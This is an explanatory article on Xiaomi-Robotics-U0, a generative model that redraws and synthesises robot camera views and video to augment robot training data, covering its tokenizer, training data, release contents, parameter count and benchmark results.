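# Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a model that generates training data for robots

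## What Xiaomi released and why robots lack training data

Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 (U0) is a generative model that produces images and video of robots at work. Engineers can add its output to the recordings that robots learn from. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars, announced U0 on 15 July 2026 and put code and model weights online. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* by Li, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), is dated 13 July and gives the model's size as 38 billion parameters.

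Xiaomi presented U0 as a way to ease the shortage of robot training data. *小米开源Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (辛, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that a team with recordings of a real robot can use U0 to give them new objects, lighting and backgrounds without recording again. U0 can also generate situations that are dangerous or rare for a real robot, according to the article. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, wrote on social media that U0 came from the company's humanoid robot team and would help the industry with the "data famine" in training humanoid robots, as 钟 (2026) reported in *小米发布并开源380亿参数具身生成模型Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*.

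Robots lack recordings that pair every camera image with the exact movement a robot made at that moment, even though pictures and video fill the internet.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, the robot's joint state and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into movements. The joint state consists of the current angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. Roboticists call many of these policies vision-language-action models. Xiaomi's team used one of them, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, to test whether U0's images are useful to a real robot.

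Policies of this kind learn by imitation. An operator steers the robot through a task while a computer stores, moment by moment, the camera images, the joint state and the action, meaning the movement that the robot made next. One such recording is a demonstration. During training the policy receives the images, joint state and instruction from a stored moment and outputs a movement. An algorithm compares this output with the recorded movement and shifts the policy's parameters a little, so as to shrink the difference. In simplified form, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

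$$\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t, q_t, c),\; a_t\big).$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the camera images at moment $t$, $q_t$ for the joint state, $c$ for the instruction and $a_t$ for the recorded action. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the recorded action. Real policies differ in how they produce a movement and measure the error, but they need these quantities together. A million photographs of towels would supply many examples of $o_t$ but none of $a_t$, so there would be nothing to compare the policy's output with.

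Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a two-armed robot sends its joint state and three pictures to a server once a second. The server runs the policy and returns a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out until the next exchange. A camera at head height and one on each wrist take the pictures at the same moment, and the three pictures together are called a multi-view observation. The head camera shows the whole table, while each wrist camera gives a close view of whatever the gripper is about to touch.

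Both the pictures and the movements depend on the robot's embodiment, which includes its arms, grippers and camera positions. A command that closes one robot's gripper around a cup may make a robot with a longer forearm miss it. Mounting a camera ten centimetres lower changes every picture. Demonstrations from one embodiment are therefore only partly useful for another, which divides an already small supply of data into even smaller sets.

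### Why the recordings are scarce

Developers first train a modern policy on a broad mixture of recordings, often from many types of robot. Anyone who wants it to do a particular task then continues training it on demonstrations of that task. This second stage, post-training, still takes a lot of time and labor. Li and colleagues collected about 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three tabletop tasks: storing earphones in their case, folding a towel and packing a box. Xiaomi elsewhere advertises 20 hours as a notably small amount for teaching a robot to put earbuds into a case. Each hour requires a robot and an operator, and somebody has to reset the table after every attempt.

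The robotics industry has tried several ways to collect more training data. 雷峰网's *给机器人造一座「数据工厂」，小米 Robotics-U0 如何破解具身智能最难的一道题？* describes factory workers in India who wear head cameras as they assemble and sort goods, and Tesla staff in camera helmets who repeatedly pick up cups and wipe tables for the company's Optimus robot. Some data firms pay ordinary people to film themselves doing laundry and washing dishes. The article heavily favours Xiaomi's pitch, but its account of the economics is sound. Developers of language models could use text that people had already written for other reasons, but no such supply of robot joint angles existed. Adding machines and operators produces more recordings, but costs rise in proportion and rare situations remain rare. Footage of human hands also contains no robot joint states or actions, so someone has to estimate them afterwards.

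Recording time multiplies as a team adds more kinds of variation. If each combination took 40 hours, recording one task on ten table surfaces under each of ten kinds of lighting would take 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour days with a single robot. In practice, a team records in one laboratory under the existing lighting and hopes that the policy will work elsewhere.

Often it does not cope, because the sum in the formula above includes only recorded moments. If every demonstration took place on the same few tablecloths under white light, a policy can reach a low error by relying on the contrast between the towel and those particular cloths. This shortcut fails in out-of-distribution conditions, meaning conditions unlike those in the training data. Li and colleagues tested robots under low light, coloured light and moving disco-ball patterns, and on tablecloths absent from the demonstrations.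 Some robots reached for a projected spot of light instead of the object. Others could not find the edge of a towel on a cloth that resembled it, or missed an earbud under strongly coloured light. These errors still occurred, but less often, after training with U0's images.

Xiaomi changes only $o_t$ in the formula. From the 40 hours of demonstrations per task, the team generated about 40 more with different backgrounds, lighting and textures but the same joint states and actions. Xiaomi measured task completion progress, the share of a task's ordered milestones that a robot completes, averaged over trials. Xiaomi's *Unified Embodied Synthesis with World Foundation Models*, the project page for U0, reports that π0.5 averaged 81.0% in familiar conditions and 36.9% under the unfamiliar cloths and lights, and that the generated recordings raised the lower figure to 63.2%.

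This remedy is limited because each generated recording repeats an arm movement that somebody has already demonstrated. The policy can practise with many more appearances, but it gains no new grasps. 郑 made a similar point on the day of the announcement in *小米开源具身生成大模型U0，要给机器人批量“造数据”*, writing that open models of this sort cannot fully replace data from real robots or solve all the difficulties of physical contact. Scenes that U0 invents from scratch, including the promised dangerous and rare ones, have no recorded actions attached, and the robot test did not use them.

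### What U0 generates

An ordinary image generator can produce pictures of robots that are good enough for most purposes, but training data must meet two further conditions. First, the camera views must agree with one another. If the head camera shows a cup to the left of a plate, both wrist cameras must show the same cup in the same place, from their own angles. Second, the images must match the recorded arm movement. If a generator redraws the table and moves the cup three centimetres to the right, a viewer would hardly notice, but the recorded action would still close the gripper where the cup used to be, and the policy would train on a grasp at empty air. Li and colleagues found errors of this sort in images from GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's general image model. Each view looked convincing alone, but objects changed position from one camera to the next and surfaces warped.

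U0 performs six tasks with one set of methods. Text-to-image generation makes an ordinary picture from a description, and image editing alters one or more pictures according to an instruction. Scene generation takes a text description and a named robot type and produces a multi-view observation, which shows the view from each of that robot's cameras before it starts to move. Transfer redraws a recorded observation in new surroundings while keeping its geometry and the robot's pose; this task produced the extra 40 hours. Video generation takes a first observation and an instruction and produces the frames that follow. The sixth task breaks a long job into steps, alternating a line of text for each step with pictures of the scene as the job goes on.

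Accounts differ on the number of these tasks. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, and the Chinese press list four because Xiaomi's announcement groups text-to-image generation with editing. The project page lists the two separately, for a total of five. The step-by-step task was not on the public list until September.

The video task makes U0 a world model in the usual sense, a model that predicts the next view from the current view and the robot's action. A policy, by contrast, chooses the action based on the view. With a good enough world model, a developer could in principle test a robot's actions in generated video before risking hardware. Other tasks, such as redrawing a tablecloth, don't involve this kind of prediction. Li and colleagues still train all the tasks together because they reason that a model adapted with robot recordings alone tends to lose the broad visual knowledge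 it gained from ordinary images.

### Xiaomi's other robot models

Five months earlier, Xiaomi had released Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language-action model with 4.7 billion parameters that controls robots. Lei Jun announced it on 12 February 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, handles vague instructions and spatial relations. A diffusion transformer, a network that refines random noise step by step, produces the movements. Gasgoo reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 beat 30 competing models on LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv, three sets of simulated robot tasks. Good scores in simulation are weaker evidence than trials on a real arm, where the programmer doesn't control lighting and friction.

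Much of *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) concerns speed. A policy of this size takes time to compute, and a robot that stops during each computation moves jerkily. Xiaomi therefore trained the policy for asynchronous execution, in which the arm continues its current batch of movements while the computer works out the next. The first stage of training combined recordings from many embodiments with general image-and-text data so that the policy would keep the visual knowledge of the model it was built on. Xiaomi was thus already trying to prevent forgetting before U0. On 27 April, Xiaomi (2026) added the complete post-training code and the earbud demonstration that had required 20 hours of data.

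U0 generates training images for policies like this one but doesn't control robots itself, so its images are useful for robotics only to the extent that a policy learns from them. Li and colleagues ran the robot test with π0.5, another company's model, instead of Xiaomi's own policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. That was sensible, because a gain in π0.5 can't come from tailoring U0's images to Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Xiaomi has meanwhile continued to gather data the expensive way, and its next policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, learned from more than 100,000 hours of real recordings. *小米发布具身领域新模型* (快科技, 2026) dates the release of U0's successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, to 2 December 2026.

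### What anyone can download

The July release was less complete than the first reports suggested. 辛 and 钟 both wrote that Xiaomi had opened all the code and weights, and Open Source For You's *Unified Model Advances Robot Training* describes U0 as "fully open-sourced". On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Xiaomi (2026) listed only the main weights, a faster variant called FlashAR that generates many pieces of an image at once, the image tokenizer, and code for running the model. The tokenizer converts pictures to and from tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary that U0 uses for both text and images. The video weights were "coming soon", so one of the four announced capabilities was public only as sample clips and a script, and nobody outside the company had the weights to run it. The list also contained no training code.

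In September, Xiaomi (2026) closed most of the gap by adding a smaller model, U0-4B, and two "Sequence" versions, one large and one small, which handle video and the step-by-step task. It released the Sequence versions in place of the video weights it had promised in July.

| Weights | Released | Tasks | Backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | July 2026 | Text-to-image, editing, scene generation, transfer | Standard or vLLM |
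| U0-FlashAR | July 2026 | Text-to-image, editing, scene generation, transfer | Standard or vLLM |
| U0-4B | September 2026 | Text-to-image, editing, scene generation, transfer | Not specified for this version |
| U0-Sequence | September 2026 | Steps of a task, video | Standard |
| U0-4B-Sequence | September 2026 | Steps of a task, video | Standard |

A backend is the software that runs the model. The standard backend, which programmers call eager execution, is the simplest to install but the slowest. With the main weights, it takes about seven and a half minutes to generate a single large image. The alternative is vLLM, an open-source engine that processes many requests in a batch. Xiaomi supplies its own patches for vLLM, which work with only one version of the engine and need separate installations for the main model and for FlashAR. Xiaomi lists only the standard backend for the Sequence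 versions, so generating video in quantity is slow.

It is unclear whether Xiaomi has released the training code. On its September page, Xiaomi announces in the news list that it has open-sourced the code, but further down promises it for "a future release". Le Fil Robotique's *Xiaomi ouvre en open source son modèle du monde incarné Robotics-U0* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article by the news site Pandaily, reports that the training scripts went online in early September. That would suggest that Xiaomi published the code and forgot to delete the old promise, though Pandaily may have relied on the same news list.

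Xiaomi's model pages show a licence badge but do not name the licence in their text. The label "open source" in a headline does not specify what a company may do with the weights or with the images it generates using the model. According to Le Fil Robotique, Xiaomi advises teams to check the licence before putting U0 into production.

The team trained U0 on robot videos from other groups' collections, including AgiBotWorld-Beta and RoboMIND, and from MiBot, a private collection. Neither the July nor the September list of releases includes a dataset. The lists also omit the 40 hours of demonstrations per task and the π0.5 policies that Xiaomi trained on them. An outside laboratory can run U0 and judge its pictures, but it would have to record its own demonstrations to check the gain on a real robot.

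## How text and images become one sequence of tokens

U0 is an autoregressive model, meaning that it generates a sequence by predicting each token from those before it, as language models do with text. The method suits text because words and word fragments fit in a numbered list. Images have no ready-made list of units, so U0 relies on a separate neural network, its image tokenizer, to provide one.

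### From pixels to tokens

The first part of the tokenizer, the encoder, shrinks an image by a factor of 16 in each direction, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and holds a vector, here a list of 256 numbers that describes the patch. The tokenizer compares this vector with a codebook, a numbered list of vectors that it learned during training, and keeps only the number of the best match, which is the token. The image becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, normally ordered row by row from the top left. To recover a picture, a second network, the decoder, looks up the vector for each token and computes the pixels.

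U0 takes its codebook from its base model, Emu3.5, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in October 2025. The codebook has 131,072 entries (Cui, Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Emu3.5*), so identifying one takes 17 bits, whereas the 256 pixels of an uncompressed patch take 6,144. The decoder therefore works from about 1/360 of the original data and has to fill in the rest from what it learned about ordinary pictures.

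The tokenizer distorts small details most. In a test on images of 512 by 512 pixels, Cui and colleagues found that 72% of large lettering was still correct after encoding and decoding, but only 13% of small lettering. The tokenizer probably distorts thin cables and the edges of an earbud seen from the head camera in a similar way. U0 cannot recover these details because it receives only the tokens, not the original pixels.

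### How the tokenizer learns its codebook

A codebook has to be large to describe many kinds of patch, but older tokenizers made poor use of large ones. During training, such a tokenizer picks the entry closest to each encoder vector and reconstructs the image from the entries it picked. The training algorithm then adjusts the encoder, the decoder and those entries to reduce the error. The other entries stay fixed while the encoder's output drifts away from them, so the tokenizer becomes even less likely to pick them. Researchers call this codebook collapse. In *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization* (2024), Shi, Luo and colleagues trained an older design called VQGAN with 16,384 entries, and it used only 5.3% of them.

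Their own method, IBQ, adjusts every entry at every step. It first multiplies the encoder vector $z$ with each codebook entry to get a similarity score, and converts the scores into probabilities. With a codebook of three entries, these might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A token must stand for a single entry, so IBQ also forms the hard choice (1, 0, 0). It combines the two lists as follows:

$$\text{Ind} = \text{Ind}_{\text{hard}} - \text{sg}[\text{Ind}_{\text{soft}}] + \text{Ind}_{\text{soft}}, \qquad z_q = \text{Ind}^{\top}\mathcal{C}$$

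Here $\text{Ind}_{\text{soft}}$ is the list of probabilities, $\text{Ind}_{\text{hard}}$ is the hard choice, $\mathcal{C}$ is the codebook, and $z_q$ is the vector that goes to the decoder. The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient" and means that the training algorithm treats the expression in brackets as a constant.

When the tokenizer reconstructs an image, the two soft terms cancel, so the decoder receives exactly the first codebook entry. When the training algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate adjustments, the constant term has no effect and only the last term matters. The probabilities in that term depend on all three entries, so the algorithm adjusts all three, generally the likelier ones most.

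With this change alone, codebook use in Shi and colleagues' experiment rose from 5.3% to 98%. The reconstruction error fell from 3.98 to 1.67 on rFID, a measure that compares the statistics of original and reconstructed images. A later version with 262,144 entries reached an rFID of 1.00 and used 84% of its entries, but one pass through the training images took nine hours, compared with four for VQGAN. The team also tried feeding the decoder a weighted blend of all entries during training. Codebook use fell to 2.5%, and reconstruction failed almost completely once the tokenizer had to choose single entries. Updating every entry is therefore not enough unless the tokenizer also chooses single entries during training.

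For Emu3.5, BAAI enlarged the tokenizer to 455 million parameters. It also trained part of the decoder to match the features of SigLIP, a model that links images with text, so that the tokens would reflect what an object is as well as its colour and texture. Zhuoyan Luo, co-lead author on the IBQ paper, was a core contributor to this tokenizer.

### What fits in the context window

Emu3.5 takes its 151,854 text tokens from the Qwen family of language models. BAAI added the 131,072 codebook entries to the same list, for a vocabulary of 282,926. The transformer, the neural network that processes the sequence, learns a separate vector of 5,120 numbers for each word fragment or image patch in the vocabulary, then handles both kinds in the same way. A sequence can start with a sentence, continue with 4,096 image tokens and return to text.

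The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, including both the material it receives and what it generates. For U0 the limit is 32,768. Pictures use up this allowance quickly:

| Image size in pixels | Grid of patches | Tokens per image | Most images in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 640 × 480 | 40 × 30 | 1,200 | 27 |
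| 768 × 768 | 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 14 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 8 |

In practice slightly fewer fit, because the text and the markers around each image also take up tokens. To redraw the views of a robot's three cameras at the largest size, U0 would need three depth maps as input and would produce three pictures as output. These six images would take 24,576 tokens, leaving 8,192 for the description. With five cameras, the images would take 40,960 tokens and exceed the window, so they would have to be smaller. The window also limits the length of video. At five frames per second, 32 frames of 512 by 512 pixels last 6.4 seconds.

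### One prediction rule for six tasks

*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* describes all of the model's tasks with one formula:

$$P(\mathcal{Y}\mid\mathcal{C}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \mathcal{C})$$

In this formula $\mathcal{C}$ is the context, which is everything the user supplies, rather than the codebook it denoted earlier. The target $\mathcal{Y}$ is the sequence of $T$ tokens that the model should produce, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the target tokens before it. The formula writes the probability of a whole picture as a product of thousands of probabilities, one for each token given the context and the tokens before it. This factorization is exact for any sequence, but the transformer's estimates of the individual probabilities are approximate.

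At each position, the transformer assigns a probability to each of the 282,926 items in the vocabulary. During training, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It can do this for every position in one pass because the training data already contains the whole sequence. Generation is slower because the model has to choose a token, add it to the sequence and run again, which takes 4,096 runs for one large image. Xiaomi later reduced the number of runs by generating many tokens at once along diagonals.

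The tasks differ in what comes before the target, as the training formats of Li and colleagues show:

| Task | Context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | Description | One image |
| Image editing | One to three images and an instruction | One image |
| Scene generation | Robot type and scene description | One image per camera |
| Transfer | Scene description and a depth map per camera | One image per camera |
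| Video | Task instruction and first frame, sometimes with pictures of the robot's planned positions | 15 to 25 frames |
| Steps of a task | Task instruction and first observation | Text and images in turn |

The formula also shows how U0 can keep its camera views consistent. When U0 generates a wrist view, $y_{<t}$ includes the tokens it has already produced for the head view. If those tokens show a red cup beside a plate, the model can give a higher probability to tokens that show the same cup from another angle. A program that generated each view separately could use only the text description. The formula doesn't guarantee consistency, because the model has to learn from examples how an object's appearance changes between cameras.

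Other world models for robots often use separate prediction heads, the final parts of a network that turn its internal calculations into outputs. One head might produce images while another produces joint angles. Each head can suit its own kind of output, but developers have to design and balance them, and a new task may need a new head. U0's main model has a single head, so everything it handles has to be text or image tokens. For the video task, a program even turns the robot's movements into pictures, using the recorded actions and a geometric model of the robot. U0 cannot control a robot itself because it has no head for joint angles.

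Diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step, are the most common alternative for images. Each step revises the whole picture, so a later step can correct an earlier mistake, whereas a standard autoregressive model keeps every token it has chosen. Diffusion models also usually work with continuous numbers, which avoids the information loss caused by a codebook. The advantage of U0's approach is that one network can alternate between text and pictures and build on a trained language model. The two methods can be combined. Emu3.5 has an optional diffusion decoder that turns the same tokens into an image at twice the resolution. In the lettering test, this decoder raised the share of correct small text from 13% to 19%.

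Li and colleagues argue that a single objective lets the tasks share knowledge. This is plausible, since a model that learns from ordinary photographs how a wooden table looks under a lamp can use that knowledge when it redraws a robot's workspace. But the team did not compare U0 with a version that had separate heads, or with a diffusion model trained on the same data. The results therefore show that the single objective works, but not whether another design would have worked better.

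### From Qwen3-32B to Emu3.5 to U0

Much of what U0 can do comes from two earlier models, Qwen3-32B and Emu3.5. Qwen3-32B is a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. BAAI used Qwen3-32B's parameters as the starting point for Emu3.5, so Emu3.5 could already handle text when its training on images began.

BAAI trained Emu3.5 on about 13 trillion tokens. More than half of the training mix was still frames from online videos, interleaved with transcripts of the speech. The frames came from 63 million videos averaging six and a half minutes, or about 790 years of footage in total. The team kept an average of about one frame every four seconds. From a cooking video, the model might receive a picture of a whole onion, the cook's explanation and then a picture of the chopped onion. To predict the last picture, it has to learn something about what people do with onions. BAAI then trained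 the model on another 150 billion tokens of examples for particular tasks, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which automatic scoring programs rated the model's output.

After training, Emu3.5 could generate and edit images, illustrate instructions step by step, and create an image to match a depth map. Its training data included 973,000 robot examples, most of them from the public collection Open X-Embodiment. These examples alternated text with images of the scene, as U0's step-by-step task does.

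Cui and colleagues tested this ability on 331 starting scenes. ChatGPT, as the judge, rated Emu3.5's sequence better in 67.1% of cases and the sequence from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image better in 30.5%. This is modest evidence for robotics, because no robot carried out the steps and an automatic judge can miss a physically impossible grasp. The test does show that Xiaomi started from a model that could already draw robots at work. Xiaomi mainly added views that agree across several cameras, transfer from several depth maps at once, and video that follows a given robot movement.

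The two projects also share people. Xinghang Li, who led U0, helped prepare Emu3.5's data and was a core contributor to the training stage that included the robot examples. Yueze Wang, who later worked on U0's data and training, was also a core contributor to that stage. U0's own training data came to about 106 billion tokens, less than 1% of Emu3.5's total.

### Whether U0 has 34 or 38 billion parameters

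The main model has 34 billion parameters, although Xiaomi first announced 38 billion. The larger figure appears in the technical report, on the project page and in Xiaomi's July model card. On the same card, Hugging Face, which counts the parameters in uploaded files, showed 34 billion for the main weights. Xiaomi changed its own figure to 34 billion in the September card.

The lower figure matches Emu3.5, which has 34.1 billion parameters. Of these, 31.2 billion are in its 64 transformer layers. The other 2.9 billion are in two tables with 5,120 numbers for each vocabulary item, one for reading tokens and one for scoring possible next tokens:

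$$2 \times 282{,}926 \times 5{,}120 \approx 2.9\ \text{billion}$$

The image tokens account for about 1.3 billion of the parameters. The other 32.8 billion match the size of Qwen3-32B. Xiaomi thus continued training Emu3.5 without making the main model noticeably larger. The image tokenizer can't account for the missing 4 billion either, since it has less than half a billion parameters and comes as a separate file.

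The most likely explanation is the faster FlashAR variant. It has a second prediction head, which predicts the token below a given patch while the original head predicts the one to its right. Zhou, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *FlashAR* and tested it on Emu3.5. They branch the second head off before the network's final layer. If that head consisted only of another scoring table for the full vocabulary, it would add 1.4 billion parameters and bring the total to about 35.5 billion. Adding five transformer layers to the head, at just under half a billion parameters each, would bring the total to 38 billion, which matches the figure Li and colleagues report. They don't break that figure down, so the size of the added head is an inference.

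The lower parameter count is the relevant one for anyone who wants to run the main model. Its weights take two bytes per parameter, or about 68 gigabytes of memory before the model processes any tokens. For the smaller U0-4B, Hugging Face counts 5 billion parameters, more than the name suggests. The name probably refers to the size of the underlying language model before it gained the image vocabulary, which takes up a larger share of a small model.

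## The training data and how much general image ability remained

Xiaomi made U0 by training Emu3.5 on about 106 billion more tokens, aiming to teach it about robots while preserving its general abilities. Further training can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because all of its tasks share the same parameters. If every new example shows a robot arm over a table, training can overwrite what the model uses to draw a harbour at dusk.

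In *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, Li and colleagues argue that earlier world models for robots lost some of their general ability during training. Developers started with a model trained on images and video from the internet, then continued training it only on robot recordings or first-person footage. These collections are small by comparison and highly repetitive. They conclude that the adapted model "inevitably" generalises less well and produces less varied scenes. That would be a serious fault in U0, which is meant to show robots in surroundings that nobody has recorded.

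Their remedy is to keep ordinary image tasks in the training mix. In simplified form, training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{robot}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_{\text{robot}}$ for its average error on robot examples, $L_{\text{general}}$ for its average error on ordinary images and edits, and $\lambda$ for the share of general examples. With $\lambda = 0$, the second term disappears, and the error on ordinary images can grow because training no longer penalizes it. A larger $\lambda$ protects general ability but leaves a smaller share of training for robot examples. Li and colleagues don't report the share they used.

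### Sources and amounts

The training data consists of two sets. The single-step set has 9.5 million samples and 56.4 billion tokens. In each sample, the model produces its whole output at once, for example one picture or one multi-view observation. A sample averages about 5,900 tokens, slightly fewer than six pictures of 512 by 512 pixels would take. The sequential set has 2.6 million video clips and 49.6 billion tokens, or about 19,000 per clip. Clips make up about a fifth of all samples but 47% of the tokens.

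| Domain | Collections |
|---|---|
| General images with text | ShareGPT4V and similar collections |
| Real robots | AgiBotWorld-Beta, Open X-Embodiment, RoboMIND, RoboCOIN, MiBot |
| Simulated robots | RoboTwin2.0, GenieSim, InternData-A1 |
| Driving | Cosmos-Drive-Dreams |
| First-person walking | EgoWalk |
| 3D scans of places | ScanNet++ v2, DL3DV-10K |
| Video games | Open-P2P |

Xiaomi recorded its private MiBot collection with several cameras per robot. Li and colleagues don't report MiBot's size or how much each of the other collections contributed to the training data. They use simulation partly for scenes that would be difficult or dangerous to record with a real robot.

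Although U0 draws tabletops, Li and colleagues include driving footage and video games for variety. Driving scenes add weather and changing light, and games add styles that no camera would capture. The 3D scans are more directly useful because they show the same place from many angles with accurate geometry. A model can learn from them how a chair or a cup looks different as the camera moves, which U0 needs to keep its head and wrist views consistent.

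The team also built editing examples in which the camera position or the time changes. Others use skeletons, depth maps, outlines or masks that mark each object's area, which the team extracted from images with existing software. These examples fall between the two terms of the formula because they show ordinary scenes but train the sense of geometry that the robot tasks require.

### How software labelled the recordings

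Most of the raw recordings came with only a rough description of the task. U0 needs much more detail, because it can't learn to draw a steel bowl under a desk lamp from a picture labelled "pack the box". Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model from Alibaba, to write most of the detailed descriptions.

The pipeline first selects sharp frames from each video, whether or not the video shows a robot. Qwen3-VL then captions each one, describing the overall layout, what the objects are doing and where they are relative to one another.

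For robot recordings, it also writes a description in five separate parts. If a robot is folding a towel, these might be:

- **workspace:** a white table with a blue cloth
- **task objects:** a grey towel
- **irrelevant objects:** a mug near the edge
- **lighting:** bright white light from above
- **background:** a laboratory wall with shelves

Because the parts are separate, an engineer can later change the lighting, say, and leave the other four alone.

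To tell the towel from the mug, the pipeline has to track what the robot is doing at each moment, so it divides every recording into subtasks. It uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups similar data points. Each data point is a moment in the recording, described by the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. Moments from one phase of the work, such as reaching for the towel, tend to be similar and form a dense group. HDBSCAN does not require the number of groups in advance, which is useful because the number of steps varies between tasks. The pipeline marks a boundary where the recording passes from one group to the next and saves the frames around it. Qwen3-VL uses these frames to write a plan with the start and end of each subtask.

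The joint and gripper data probably locate a grasp more precisely than a vision-language model could by watching the video. BAAI had used a related method for Emu3.5. *Emu3.5* reports that software picked out frames from the Open X-Embodiment recordings with strong motion or a change in the gripper, and an earlier Qwen model merged and described the segments. People divided another 13,000 recordings by hand.

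The last label is the depth map. Most cameras record only colour, so Li and colleagues estimate depth with Video Depth Anything, a neural network that infers distance from ordinary footage. Brighter pixels in its maps represent points closer to the camera. The network keeps its estimates consistent over time, whereas a program that treated each frame separately might place the same table slightly nearer in one frame than in the next.

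One labelled moment can provide two training examples, one for scene generation and one for transfer, because U0 has to produce the same original camera images in both. Nobody needs to film the same movement in different rooms, because U0 learns to fill a given geometry with whatever the text describes.

Li and colleagues don't report a human check of these labels or an error rate, and any remaining mistakes go into the training data. For example, if Qwen3-VL labels a cup as being to the left of a plate when it is on the right, U0 is trained on an incorrect example of "left".

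### Filtering and rebalancing

Automatic filters remove blurred and low-quality images. Another filter checks whether the gripper data match the images, presumably because with a delay of half a second, an open gripper could be labeled as closed. The team also discards entire recordings that have damaged images, misaligned timestamps or missing joint and action data, or in which the robot fails or never touches anything.

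Leaving out failures makes sense when the aim is to produce good demonstrations, but it could be a drawback for the video task. A world model trained on few missed grasps may show a successful grasp even when the planned movement would miss.

After filtering, the data still contained many near-copies, since robot laboratories repeat the same task hundreds of times. Li and colleagues group samples by features such as the goal, the scene, the objects and their arrangement, the phase of the task and the skill involved. They reduce the number of samples with the same robot, task and object, and give more weight to rare objects and skills and to the moments when a robot grasps, places or releases something. Giving each collection a fixed share of the training would be simpler, but it would not reduce repetition within a collection that consisted mostly of a single arm lifting a single cup.

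These moments are short but matter most to a policy. In a ten-second recording, the gripper may take half a second to close, so a random frame would show it closing only one time in twenty. But the team doesn't give the weights used for the rebalancing or test how it affects U0's images.

### Two training setups

In single-step training, U0 learns text-to-image generation, image editing, scene generation and transfer together. The first two tasks make up the general term in the formula. In sequential training, it learns from subtask descriptions alternating with pictures of the result, and from robot videos at several frame rates.

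The protection against forgetting seems to apply only to single-step training. Li and colleagues list no ordinary images or edits for the sequential setup, and the five video collections they name all show robots. This means $\lambda$ in the formula would be zero or close to it, which is the practice they criticise in earlier work.

How much this matters depends on how the two setups fit together. Xiaomi's project page calls them complementary stages, which suggests that one followed the other, but it doesn't specify whether sequential training started from the single-step model or directly from Emu3.5. The company's July model card, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, lists weights for only the four single-step tasks and announces a separate video model. If sequential training came second, it therefore probably did not affect the image model. The video model may have lost more general image ability, but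 Li and colleagues report no test of this.

### The test of general ability

Li and colleagues tested the image model on two public benchmarks to measure how much of its general ability to generate and edit images it had kept. GenEval checks whether a generated picture matches a short prompt, such as "three apples" or "a dog to the right of a chair". ImgEdit tests single edits to an existing picture, and an AI judge scores each edit from 1 to 5. The team compared U0 with Qwen-Image, an image model from Alibaba.

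U0 scored 0.74 on GenEval and Qwen-Image 0.87. The two models did equally well with one object, two objects and colours. U0 was much worse at counting (0.49 against 0.89). It also did worse at placing objects (0.60 against 0.76) and at attribute binding, or giving each of several objects its own colour (0.53 against 0.77). On ImgEdit, U0 scored 4.08 and Qwen-Image 4.27. Li and colleagues conclude that U0 kept strong general abilities "without catastrophic forgetting".

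The comparison can't support this conclusion because U0 was built from Emu3.5, not Qwen-Image. Measuring what U0 lost in training would require comparing it with Emu3.5, and Li and colleagues give no scores for that model. Xiaomi's project page has twenty successful edits, including one that turns a bird into a rabbit and one that restyles a photograph as clay animation. These show that U0 can still edit ordinary pictures, but not how often it succeeds, because Xiaomi chose the examples.

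### A comparison with Emu3.5

Emu3.5's scores are available elsewhere. BAAI reports 0.86 on GenEval in *Emu3.5*. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TorchUMM*, ran 15 models that handle both images and text through the same test software, and they obtained 0.82 for Emu3.5. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UniPath*, a paper on how such models choose their reasoning steps, break this result down by category:

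| GenEval category | Qwen-Image | Emu3.5, outside test | U0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Position | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Attribute binding | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Counting accounts for half of U0's overall gap to Qwen-Image, but Emu3.5 was already as poor at counting as U0, so the robot training probably did not cause this weakness. Position and attribute binding, by contrast, make up almost nine tenths of the difference between Emu3.5 and U0. Emu3.5 placed objects more accurately than Qwen-Image, while U0 places them much less accurately than either.

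U0 also needs these skills for its main work, since a scene description may ask for a red cup to the left of a white plate. It trained on many robot scenes, so it may do better on them than on GenEval's prompts. One possible but untested cause of the decline is that "left" and "right" can change between a head camera and a wrist camera, which would make the captions of multi-view observations confusing.

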